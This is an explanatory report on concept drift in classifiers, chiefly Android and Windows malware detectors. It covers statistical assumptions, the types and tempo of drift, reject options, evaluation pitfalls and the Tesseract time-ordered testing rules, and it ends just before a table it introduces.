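# Concept drift in closed-world classification: how classes change over time and when a classifier should refuse to decide

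## What a trained classifier assumes about future data

Concept drift is change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives, relative to the data it learned from. The problem is best known from classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam filters, antivirus scanners and programs that name the animal in a photograph. Developers usually train a classifier once, on examples collected up to some date, and then run it for months or years on inputs created after that date. As the inputs change, errors tend to accumulate. One response is to withhold the classifier's answer on inputs where it is probably wrong and pass those inputs to a person.

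*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a function g from a feature space X, whose points are lists of numbers describing the inputs, to a label space Y, a finite list of classes. Its main example is Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin represents each app as a list of numbers, each of which is 1 if the app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 if not. Training assigns a weight to every component. To classify a new app, Drebin adds up the weights of the components present and checks which side of a boundary the sum falls on.

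A classifier's weights do not change after training, so it gives the same list of numbers the same label in 2018 as in 2014, even if the apps that produce such lists have changed. It also gives every list a label from Y, even a list unlike anything in the training data.

### Independent draws and exchangeable order

Applying a trained classifier to next year's inputs requires a justification from outside the classifier itself, usually the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that a single probability distribution produces every example, past and future, and no example influences another, as with repeated rolls of one die. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, calls this the most standard assumption in machine learning. If it holds, a developer can set aside part of the old data, measure the error rate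 there, and expect roughly the same rate on future inputs.

Jacob Bernoulli relied on i.i.d. data for his law of large numbers, and Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes change over time, so probabilities do too. Vovk, who retells the exchange, agrees that the i.i.d. assumption is very limited but is unsure whether theory would do better with a different starting point.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes a sequence of examples as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, the sequence (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)). Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the converse is false. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because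 every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods behind one of the main approaches to rejection, and most of its results need only exchangeability, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d., but it also rules out drift. If the apps of 2018 differ systematically from those of 2014, the order of the data matters, and neither assumption holds. For infinite sequences, the two assumptions are nearly the same. De Finetti's theorem, which Vovk sets out, shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though a single distribution had been chosen at random at the start and every example had then been drawn from it independently.

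Cross-validation, a common way of testing classifiers, hides concept drift because it splits the data into training and test parts at random, regardless of date. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, point out that such a split effectively guarantees that any attack in the test part also appears in the training part. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, instead trained well-known Android malware detectors only on apps older than the test apps, and kept the share of malicious apps realistic. They found that performance could be as much as 50% lower than in experiments without these constraints.

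### Two meanings of "closed world"

Authors who write about drift often state that classifiers make a "closed-world assumption". They do not all mean the same thing by it.

In conformal prediction, "closed world" concerns labels only. Barbero and colleagues define it as the assumption that every new example belongs to one of the classes observed during training, and list it separately from exchangeability. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, likewise describes a closed world as one where training and test data have the same classes. Other authors include the i.i.d. assumption in the term. In *CADE*, which presents a system that detects drifting inputs by distance, Yang, Guo and colleagues write that closed-world models are built on the assumption that test data will "roughly match" the training data, though a page later they use the term for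 the assumption that all classes are known. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a closed world as one where the test data are i.i.d. draws from the training distribution, and Han, Wang and colleagues mean the same thing in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*.

Suppose a classifier separates two families of malicious apps by one feature, the number of text messages an app sends per day. Apps in family A make money from premium-rate messages and send about 50 a day, while apps in family B display advertisements and send none. The classifier's boundary is 25 messages a day.

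If family A's developers now cut the number to 10 a day so that victims are less likely to notice, every app still belongs to A or B, so the assumption about labels holds. But the distribution has changed, and the classifier assigns the new A apps to family B.

In the reverse case, a third family, C, has always made up one app in a thousand and will continue to. The distribution never changes, and the examples are i.i.d. But a random training set of 1,000 apps has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing no example of C. A classifier trained on such a set has only two labels, and both are wrong for the next C app. A larger training set would make this gap less likely, and unlimited data from a constant distribution would guarantee a complete list of classes, but real training sets are far from that limit. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) count 6,787 malware families in *EMBER2024*,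 a public collection of 3.2 million files, and 3,124 of those families have five or fewer files.

Rarity does not explain every class missing from the training data. In EMBER2024, the training period covers 52 weeks and the test period covers the next 12. Seventy-five families have at least ten files in the test period and none in the training period. If a family's files arrived independently at a constant rate, the chance that all of ten files would fall in the last 12 of the 64 weeks is below one in ten million. Most of these families were therefore probably new or newly active.

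Whether the list of classes is complete also depends on how the classes are defined. A classifier that names malware families can encounter a family missing from its list, but one that only separates malicious from benign software has a complete list, since every program is one or the other. For such a detector, a new family is a change within the malicious class, so the i.i.d. assumption fails while the closed-world assumption, in the narrow sense, still holds. Below, "closed world" refers to the list of classes and "i.i.d." to the distribution.

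### Concept drift and the option to reject

Concept drift has a broad and a strict sense. Han and colleagues define it broadly, as a change in the joint probability P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), the change can come from the mix of inputs, P(x), from the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), or from both. Some of the machine-learning literature reserves the term for changes in P(y|x). Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this stricter usage but follow the custom in computer security of calling all these shifts concept drift, because it is extremely hard in practice to tell how much error each kind has caused. This report uses the broad sense unless stated otherwise.

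A classifier that must always choose a class from Y cannot signal that its assumptions have failed. A reject option lets it do so by making no decision, which raises the number of possible outcomes from |Y|, the number of classes, to |Y| + 1. Rejection is not itself a class, because it has no training examples and a rejected app may be malicious or harmless. Usually, the classifier computes a label as before, a separate score measures how trustworthy the label is, and the system discards the label if the score is below a threshold.

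In a security pipeline, a rejected input typically goes into quarantine until an analyst or a slower automated analysis has dealt with it. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, describe the trade-off involved in rejecting inputs with two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier does decide, and selective risk is the expected loss on those inputs, which equals the error rate if all errors count equally. A stricter threshold reduces coverage and is meant to lower selective risk, but it lowers the risk only if the inputs the classifier gets wrong tend to have the lowest scores.

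### Why malware is the main test case

Every classifier in long use faces some drift, but most of the evidence on rejection under drift comes from malicious software (malware). One reason is that malware changes quickly. Miller and colleagues contrast it with speech and text recognition, where pronunciations and the shapes of letters stay relatively constant. Malware authors earn money by getting past app stores, antivirus companies and users, so they always have a reason to disguise their programs and look for new methods of attack. Harmless software changes too. Han and colleagues mention that new patches, devices and protocols change what normal behaviour looks like.

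Another reason is that the data are dated. AndroZoo, a research archive that continually collects apps from Google Play and other markets, held more than 22.6 million Android apps when Kan and colleagues drew on it. Their data set has 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They used the apps from 2014 for training and those from the remaining four years for testing. EMBER2024 has 50,500 files for each of 64 consecutive weeks, in six file formats.

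Dates are less reliable than they seem, however. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) examined the kinds of timestamp that researchers use. An attacker can easily alter the date inside an app's code, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. The date when someone first submitted an app to VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file, matched its Google Play publication date poorly. For malware from 2023, the match was no better than with random dates. Some malware also returns to circulation years after its creation. Chow and colleagues conclude that anyone modelling an app market must use the market's own publication dates.

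They also compared two respected data sets for 2014–2018. In the one that Barbero and colleagues built, new malware families steadily replaced the old ones. The other, APIGraph, showed no clear trend, and five different detectors all scored higher on it. The amount of drift in an experiment therefore depends partly on how the data were collected, so results on a single data set deserve some suspicion. Herzog and colleagues base their main comparison on Hypercube, a newer set of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 that uses publication dates from a single market.

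Labels are the bottleneck in malware classification because programs designed to deceive require expert analysis, whereas anyone who can read can label a text. Barbero and colleagues, citing Miller's group, say an average company can label 80 samples a day. Herzog and colleagues report that the security firm Kaspersky observed 815,735 new malicious Android installation packages in 2025, more than 2,200 a day. Researchers therefore take most labels from antivirus products, but these labels take time to settle. Joyce and colleagues called a file benign only if no product flagged it at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious only if five or more unrelated products did. They found 6,315 malicious files that no product had detected at first.

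Ignoring the delay in labels can inflate a detector's measured performance. Miller and colleagues trained a detector with the labels available at the time and caught 72% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. When they used training labels that had matured for months, which no working system could have had, the measured detection rate rose to 91%. Even after waiting for labels, both EMBER2024 and the data of Kan and colleagues leave out files on which the antivirus products gave no clear verdict. Those are plausibly the files for which a refusal to decide would be most useful, so the published experiments may be somewhat easier than real use.

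### Precision, recall and F1

Most malware studies report results as an F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Call a malicious app that the classifier flags a true positive (TP), a benign app that it flags a false positive (FP), a malicious app that it misses a false negative (FN), and a benign app that it passes a true negative (TN). Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

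F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If a detector is tested on 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and it catches 80 and raises 20 false alarms, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Its accuracy is 96%, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that called every app benign would reach 90% and catch nothing. F1 also depends on the mix of classes. If 500 of the apps were malicious and the rates of detection and false alarm stayed the same, F1 would rise to about 0.88. This is why Kan and colleagues keep the share of malware near 10%, a rough average of estimates that range from 6% to 16%.

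True negatives do not appear in the formula. For a classifier without a reject option this is a convenience, since the many easy benign apps cannot inflate the score. With rejection it has odd effects. Herzog and colleagues observe that F1 on the accepted inputs ignores a rejected true negative, rewards a rejected error and penalises a rejected true positive. The detector above shows how far F1 and the error rate can then part company:

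| What the system rejects | Apps accepted | Error rate among accepted | F1 among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.80 |
| 400 true negatives | 600 | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 10 false positives and 10 false negatives | 980 | 2.0% | 0.89 |
| 25 true positives and 5 false negatives | 970 | 3.6% | 0.76 |

F1 can stay the same even when rejection wastes a lot of analysts' time, as in the second row, where the system sends them 400 harmless apps for no benefit. F1 can also fall even when the error rate among accepted decisions drops. This happens in the last row because most of the rejected apps were correct detections.

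## How the statistics of a class change over time

Concept drift in the broad sense is any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call the "concept". Separating one kind of change from another means splitting this distribution into factors, which is possible in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x|y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

The first product corresponds to drawing a class and then an example of it. P(y) is the frequency of each class, and P(x|y), the class-conditional distribution, describes what members of a class look like. The second product corresponds to drawing an input from P(x), the distribution of all inputs, and then its label from P(y|x). The label is probabilistic because a malicious app and a harmless one can have identical features.

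### Four linked kinds of change

Suppose a malware detector uses a single feature, whether an app requests permission to send text messages. One app in ten is malicious. Sixty percent of malicious apps request the permission, as do 5% of harmless apps. So 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5% of all apps request it. Of those apps, 0.06 / 0.105, or 57%, are malicious, so "malicious" is the better guess for an app that requests it. In the table, one factor changes at a time, the other factor of the same product stays fixed, and the rest is recalculated.

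| What changes | Apps that are malicious | Malicious apps requesting | Harmless apps requesting | All apps requesting | Malicious, if requesting | Malicious, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Class frequencies, P(y) | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% | 75% | 9.5% |
| Look of a class, P(x\|y) | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| Mix of inputs, P(x) | 15.5% | 77% | 11% | 21% | 57% | 4.5% |
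| Deserved label, P(y\|x) | 12.4% | 68% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 80% | 4.5% |

Class frequencies change if malware authors release twice as many apps of the same kinds as before. This change is called prior shift or label shift. The features typical of a class change if malware authors find a better source of income than text messages and most authors stop requesting permission to send them.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs. It occurs if messaging apps become popular while the risk attached to each kind of app stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a weather model that starts to receive winter data. Concept shift in the strict sense is a change in the correct label for the same input. It occurs if antivirus companies used to tolerate some text-message advertising but now treat it as malicious. Webb and colleagues give the example of a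 new tax law, which changes which taxpayers count as compliant.

In every row, changing one factor also changes at least one factor of the other product. Bayes' theorem gives the link:

P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y) / P(x)

When fewer malicious apps request the permission, the chance that an app requesting it is malicious falls from 57% to 31%. The better guess switches from "malicious" to "harmless", although the definition of malware hasn't changed. A change in class frequencies, P(y), can have the same effect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) classifies such a change as drift that leaves the decision boundary valid, but this is true only if the change is small enough. If malware fell from 10% of apps to 5%, only 39% of the apps requesting the permission would be malicious, and the better guess would again switch to "harmless".

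P(x|y) can change without affecting P(y|x), but only in special cases. Suppose the developers of malicious and harmless apps adopt a new advertising library at the same rate, regardless of what else their apps contain. Both classes change, but the library's presence is not evidence of whether an app is malicious, so the probability of each label given the app's features stays the same. More often, several distributions change together. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) makes this point about P(x) and P(y|x).

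Covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct label for each input stays the same, because the classifier may never have learned the labels for the inputs it now receives. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" drift, where inputs concentrate in a region with few training examples, from "expansionary" drift, where inputs enter a region with none and the classifier has to extrapolate.

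### New classes and changed classes

New-class drift occurs when inputs arrive from a class that was absent before. Webb and colleagues write this as P_t(y) = 0 at the earlier time t and P_u(y) > 0 at the later time u. In-class evolution changes P(x|y) for an existing class while the set of classes stays the same. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) make the same distinction in *Learn to Adapt*, calling the two out-class and in-class drift. Their examples are a newly discovered class of malware and a slightly altered variant of a known one.

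For a detector that only separates malicious from harmless apps, both are changes within the malicious class, which is a mixture of families f:

P(x | malicious) = Σ_f P(f | malicious) × P(x | f)

The mixture of families that makes up the malicious class can change because a new family is added, because a family's distribution P(x|f) changes, or because the proportions of the families change. In the last case, the malicious class drifts even if each family's distribution stays the same.

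A newly named family may also resemble older ones. Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, trained a detector for Windows malware on files from January 2017, which included none from the ransomware family WannaCry. The detector also gave each file a confidence score, which was high for files close to its training data. The score was high for 55.9% of the WannaCry files that arrived later, and the detector classified more than 99.9% of those high-scoring files as malicious. Harang and Ducau infer that WannaCry shared features with earlier ransomware. For HWorld, another family missing from the January data, only 2.75% of files had a high score.

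### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change

The kinds of drift above concern what changes. Drift also has a tempo. Take the family of malicious apps that used to send 50 text messages a day and now sends 10. The change is sudden if, from some date on, every new app in the family sends 10. It is gradual if old and new versions circulate side by side while the new version's share, f_t, grows from 0 to 1:

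P_t = (1 − f_t) × P_old + f_t × P_new

Halfway through, half the apps send 50 messages and half send 10. In incremental change, the developers instead lower the number in small steps, so halfway through every app sends about 30, unlike the first or last version. Change is recurring if the family later goes back to 50.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) separates gradual from incremental change in this way, and notes that other authors call both "gradual". Webb and colleagues instead call the mixture of old and new "probabilistic" drift, and call any drift "gradual" if the distribution never moves more than a set amount within a set period. Their "incremental" drift moves steadily away from the old concept and towards the new one, so a mixture can also be incremental. Their definition of abrupt drift depends on a maximum duration that the user must choose for each application.

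Researchers also disagree about whether seasonal changes count as drift. Webb and colleagues include them as cyclical drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as unforeseeable change and therefore excludes them. Žliobaitė excludes them only if their timing is certain, so summer ice-cream sales that peak at a different time each year would count as drift.

Recurring change also makes the choice of dates to compare important. Webb and colleagues distinguish a drift's magnitude, the distance between its starting and ending distributions, from its path length, the sum of all the movement in between. From one January to the next, a purely seasonal process has a drift magnitude of zero but a long path.

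New malware can arrive quickly. Harang and Ducau collected three million Windows files a month. They found no WannaCry files in January or February 2017, one in March, 12 in April, 542 in May and 1,156 in June.

### Conflicting names

Many authors divide drift into "real" and "virtual", but they disagree about how to separate the two. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, says that real drift usually means a change in P(y|x) and virtual drift a change in P(x). It adds that some authors call real drift "concept drift" and virtual drift "data drift", while others use "concept drift" only for continuous change and call abrupt change "concept shift".

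Sources disagree on whether a change in the appearance of a class, P(x|y), is real or virtual drift. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, call it virtual, and they regard malware drift as virtual because the data vary while the concept of malware does not. *Learning from Data Streams* calls a change in P(x|y) real. If a malware family starts to send fewer text messages, the change is therefore virtual drift by the first definition and real drift by the second. Žliobaitė drops the distinction because P(y|x) depends on P(x|y) through Bayes' theorem.

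Webb and colleagues replace both words with formal definitions. Class drift is any change in P(y|x), and covariate drift is any change in P(x). Either kind is "pure" if the other distribution stays fixed. The malicious apps that dropped the permission show both kinds, so neither is pure.

Webb and colleagues defend these broad definitions against stricter ones with an example. A factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10% of each are defective. An improvement then halves the defect rate of product a. This changes P(y|x), the defect rate for a given product. It also lowers product a's share of all defects from a half to a third, so P(x|y) changes too. An earlier definition of "prior probability shift" requires P(x|y) to stay fixed, so it excludes this case. Webb and colleagues also list "prior probability shift" as a synonym for class drift, whereas elsewhere the term means a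 change in P(y).

Computer security papers use "concept drift" as a catch-all term, but its meaning varies. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, define it as any gradual or sudden change in the data's properties that affects a model's accuracy. Harang and Ducau treat concept drift, covariate shift and dataset shift as names for one phenomenon. When security papers use narrower terms, the meanings can differ from those in statistics. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, use "label drift" for the arrival of new malware families and "covariate drift" for the evolution of existing ones. In statistics, label shift is a change in how common the classes are, and covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, whereas the evolution of a malware family usually changes it.

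### Measured change within malware families

Singh and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests of how quickly a malware family's P(x|f) changes. They found very little change, although one would expect rapid change if malware constantly evolves to escape detection. They studied more than 3,500 Windows files from three families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient, with creation dates from 2003 to 2009. An antivirus company had already unpacked the files, removing the layer of compression or encryption that malware authors wrap around their code. The researchers described each program by how often each pair of consecutive processor instructions occurred in it, then compared every program in a family with one early member.

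Similarity stayed level over time, contrary to expectation. The programs in each family formed a few distinct groups that persisted throughout. Retraining on newer files also made little difference. A decision tree trained on older files told malware from harmless files with 99.78% accuracy, and one trained on newer files reached 99.69%. Of the four types of classifier, only a nearest-neighbour method changed much, performing worse when trained on the newer files.

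Singh and colleagues conclude that these families changed their protective layer and their malicious code separately, and that the code changed little. They warn against extending the result to most malware. The Agent sample is a reason for even more caution, because 1,548 of its 1,902 files carry one of just three creation times, all within ten days in December 2008. Singh and colleagues suspect that each of these groups began as a single program that was packed many times, in which case the evidence for Agent comes largely from three programs.

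Harang and Ducau reached a similar result with far more data. For the nine most common specific families that appeared in every month from January 2017 to April 2018, they measured each file's distance to the most similar file of the same family from January 2017. Only one family, the worm Ramnit-A, showed possible lasting drift. But the malicious and harmless files as a whole did change. The share on which a detector was highly confident fell by about four percentage points a quarter, while the share on which it had very low confidence rose by only about one. Harang and Ducau attribute most of the drift to familiar malware disappearing rather than new malware arriving, so the proportions of the mixture changed more than the families themselves.

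Over longer periods, some malware families change more erratically than others. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. Only ten malware families appeared in every year up to 2024. For most of these, including airpush and plankton, the overlap in features from one year to the next stayed steady. For three others, umpay, fakeapp and dnotua, it fluctuated sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018. Despite its steady overlap, plankton was among the families whose outlying apps were farthest from the family's centre.

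How much a class drifts also depends on the features used to describe it. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes 858,859 Android apps in three ways: by their file contents, their behaviour when run, and which functions in their code call which others. In the 20 largest malware families, behaviour was the most stable and the pattern of function calls was the least stable. Singh and colleagues had predicted that behaviour would drift less, because analysts group malware into families largely by what it does.

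Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, looked for change in the rules that a classifier learns. They took the six largest families of Windows malware in EMBER2024:

| Family | Files |
|---|---|
| berbew | 174,466 |
| wacatac | 77,727 |
| expiro | 74,339 |
| cosmu | 53,965 |
| xmrig | 28,633 |
| upatre | 25,296 |

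The researchers removed duplicates and about 10% of files with implausible dates, reduced 2,568 features to ten, and divided the files into two-month windows. In each window they trained a small decision tree, at most six questions deep, and tested it on the next window. Every path through such a tree is a rule, such as "if feature 3 is above 0.5 and feature 7 is below 0.2, the file is berbew". To summarise a set of rules R, they gave each feature i the score

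s_i = Σ_{r ∈ R} (conditions in rule r that use feature i) / (all conditions in rule r)

and divided the scores by their total. Comparing the scores from successive windows shows how far the tree's reasoning has shifted.

When the trees separated one family from harmless files, accuracy stayed at about 98% for xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu. For wacatac, it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year, even though the researchers retrained the tree in every window. The wacatac files from that point evidently looked very different from those of the previous two months.

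Changes in the rules predicted changes in accuracy less consistently. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 with the next window's change in accuracy for wacatac, but −0.85 for cosmu. Results were steadier when the trees separated two malware families from each other: the best measure's correlation averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.09 for cosmu to 0.81 for expiro. In the comparison with harmless files, two-week windows gave much weaker correlations, which Kalný and colleagues interpret as evidence that families change gradually.

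These correlations come from very few points, because the 64 weeks of EMBER2024 make only about seven two-month windows. With six pairs of successive windows, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The drop in wacatac's accuracy is better evidence than these correlations that families drift differently.

All these measurements also depend on which files are assigned to a family. Singh and colleagues call the notion of a family "quite fuzzy", since two analysts may place the same file in different families. If a variant changes so much that antivirus products give it a new name, it is no longer counted in its old family, which then seems more stable than it was. A family seems less stable if products give its name to unrelated programs.

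### Deliberate change and ordinary change

Malware changes partly for reasons unrelated to evasion. Singh and colleagues distinguish natural evolution, such as bug fixes and new functions, from environmental evolution, which comes from new compilers and libraries. Both also affect harmless software. They use the term polymorphic evolution for deliberate changes, in which malware authors use automatic tools to encrypt or rearrange a program so that copies with the same behaviour look different. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that obscures its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions.

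Kamol and colleagues compared each year's Android apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had drifted more than malware, especially in their function calls. They suggest that changes in Android's programming interfaces, frameworks and development practices are the likely cause.

However, a large change in features may have little effect on a classifier. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested this on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. For each test month, they trained one detector with extra malware from that month and another with extra malware and harmless apps from that month. The two performed about equally well, so adding the harmless apps hardly helped. Most of the original detector's decline in performance came from the rise of two malware families, airpush and dnotua. Airpush is one of the families whose features Haque and colleagues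 found steady, so a family can contribute to drift by becoming more common without changing much.

The two findings about harmless apps may not conflict, because they come from different data and features. They could also both be true if harmless apps changed mainly in ways that did not make them resemble malware. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to move them towards or away from a detector's boundary, whereas malware authors who want to avoid detection have to get their malware across it. This deliberate drift therefore depends on the detector in use and can start again after each update. It is uncertain how common it is, but Harang and Ducau interpreted the stability of their nine families as a sign that few malware authors in 2018 were using techniques aimed at machine-learning detectors.

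An attacker can also exploit the retraining that is meant to handle drift. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an industrial intrusion detector that its operators regularly retrain on new sensor readings. An attacker who controls some of the sensors could alter their readings slowly enough to raise no alarm. The altered readings would then enter the training data as examples of normal operation, and the retrained detector would accept them.

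## Why a fixed classifier makes more errors as classes change

Training puts a classifier's boundary where it best separates the classes in the training data. When the classes change, the boundary does not move, and the number of errors depends on how much of each class now lies on the wrong side of it.

### One boundary and three changes

Suppose a malware detector reduces each app to one score, x, which measures how suspicious its features are. In the training data, the scores of harmless apps follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of malicious apps follow N(4, 1), and the two classes are equally common. The boundary that makes the fewest errors is 2, halfway between the means. An app from either class has a 2.3% chance of falling on the wrong side. Among 1,000 apps, the detector raises about 11 false alarms and misses about 11 malicious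 apps, so its precision and recall are both 97.7%.

If malware falls to 10% of apps while both distributions stay the same, then among 1,000 apps the detector catches 98 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 harmless ones. Its precision drops to 98/118, or about 83%, and its F1 score drops from 0.98 to 0.90. Its accuracy does not change, because the error rate within each class is still 2.3%. But a better boundary now exists at a score of 2 + ln(9)/4, or 2.55, where malicious and harmless apps are equally common. With that boundary, the detector would miss 7.3% of malware but flag only 0.5% of harmless apps, and its overall error rate would be 1.2% instead of 2.3%.

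A change in how malware looks raises the error rate more. If the classes are again equally common but the mean malware score falls from 4 to 2.5, the detector misses 30.9% of malware. The false alarm rate stays at 2.3%, so the overall error rate rises from 2.3% to 16.6%. Retraining would move the boundary to 1.25 but reduce the error rate only to 10.6%, because the two classes now overlap more. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the greater overlap, and the rest comes from the outdated boundary.

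Finally, suppose a new class appears with scores around 10. Nearly all its members score above 2, so the detector labels them malicious. These labels happen to be correct if the new class is a malware family, but they are false alarms if it is a new kind of harmless app. A classifier that names families would be wrong in either case because the right name is not on its list.

### Why confidence can mislead

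Many classifiers also output a probability for each class, and a low probability might seem a good warning of drift. In the example, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of malware, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that an app is malicious divided by the probability that it is harmless:

ln [P(malicious|x) / P(harmless|x)] = x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

The probability of malware is then 1 / (1 + e^−(4x−8)). The table compares the detector's fixed probability with the correct one after each of the first two changes.

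| Score | Log-odds in the detector | Detector's probability of malware | Correct if malware falls to 10% of apps | Correct if malware's mean falls to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 20% | 91% |
| 10 | 32 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a score of 2.2, close to the boundary, the detector's probability at least shows that the decision is uncertain. At a score of 1, the detector gives a 98% probability that the app is harmless, but after malware has moved, about one in three apps with that score is malicious. After the move, the detector gives nearly half of the malware it misses a probability above 90% of being harmless, compared with about a quarter before the move, when it missed much less malware.

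The detector gives an app with a score of 10 a probability close to 1 of being malicious, although only about one in a billion malicious apps from the training distribution would score that high. If a new class of harmless apps now has scores around 10, the app is almost certainly harmless.

The cause is the way classifiers compute class probabilities. For each known class k,

P(k|x) = P(k) × p(x|k) / Σ_j P(j) × p(x|j)

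where the sum runs over all known classes. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to one. It also removes all information about how well the input fits the classes overall, because multiplying every p(x|j) by the same tiny number leaves the result unchanged. At a score of 10, the density of malicious apps is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and that of harmless apps about 8 × 10⁻²³. Both are practically zero, but the first is 80 trillion times the second, and only that ratio affects the answer.

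Neural networks usually do the same with a softmax function, which converts the raw score z_k for each class into e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), so that the results again add up to one over the known classes. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of relative fit, which can show that an input fits class A better than class B but not that it fits neither. They therefore consider it unsuitable for detecting inputs from new classes.

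In the example, confidence even grows with distance from the training data, since 4x − 8 has no upper limit. A new class with scores around 2 would get probabilities near 50% and might be noticed, but one far beyond either known class would get the highest confidence.

### Testing in time order

Cross-validation conceals these errors, because its random splits give every training set examples from the whole period.

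In the two-class example, suppose half the malware in a data set is old, with a mean score of 4, and half is new, with a mean of 2.5. Training on a random mixture, as cross-validation does, puts the best boundary at about 1.5. The detector then misses 0.6% of the old malware and 15.9% of the new, and its overall error rate is 7.5%. But a detector trained only on data from before the change has an error rate of 16.6% afterwards, more than twice the 7.5% that cross-validation would report.

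To prevent this, *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of rules and a software tool for realistic tests, both called Tesseract. Kan and colleagues later extended the study to more apps and a longer period. Tesseract's first rule is that every training example must be older than every test example.

The second rule is that the malicious and harmless apps in each test period, such as a month, must both date from that period. Otherwise, a classifier may learn to recognise an app's age instead of its purpose, for example from Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Pendlebury and colleagues found that breaking this rule raised Drebin's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.77 on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. On Kan and colleagues' larger data set, breaking it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30, so the direction of the distortion is hard to predict.

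The third rule is that the share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use, which for Android apps is about 10%. A time-ordered test can still mislead if this share is wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues tested MaMaDroid, which models the sequences in which an app's functions call one another. In time-ordered tests, its F1 score was 0.32 when malware made up 10% of both the training and test apps, and 0.96 when it made up 90% of both. A program that flagged every app in the second test would score 0.95.

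To summarise performance over time, Tesseract uses the Area Under Time (AUT). Researchers divide the test data into N successive periods and compute a measure f, such as F1, separately in each. If f(x_k) is its value in period k, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2

AUT is the area under the line that joins a classifier's successive scores over time, rescaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the AUT is (0.75 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.6. A detector that stayed at 0.6 throughout would have the same AUT, because AUT measures average performance, not the speed of decline. A low AUT is therefore evidence of decay only when compared with another result, such as the cross-validation score or the scores from the first few months.

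AUT also weights each period equally, however few examples it contains. Chow and colleagues noticed that one widely used Android data set has only 75 samples for December 2016. Leaving that month out raised the AUT of HCC, a neural network that learns from family labels, from 0.46 to 0.49.

### How quickly Android detectors decay

Kan and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014. They then tested both classifiers, without updates, on apps from the next four years. The table gives their F1 scores in cross-validation and their AUT, based on monthly F1 scores, in the time-ordered test.

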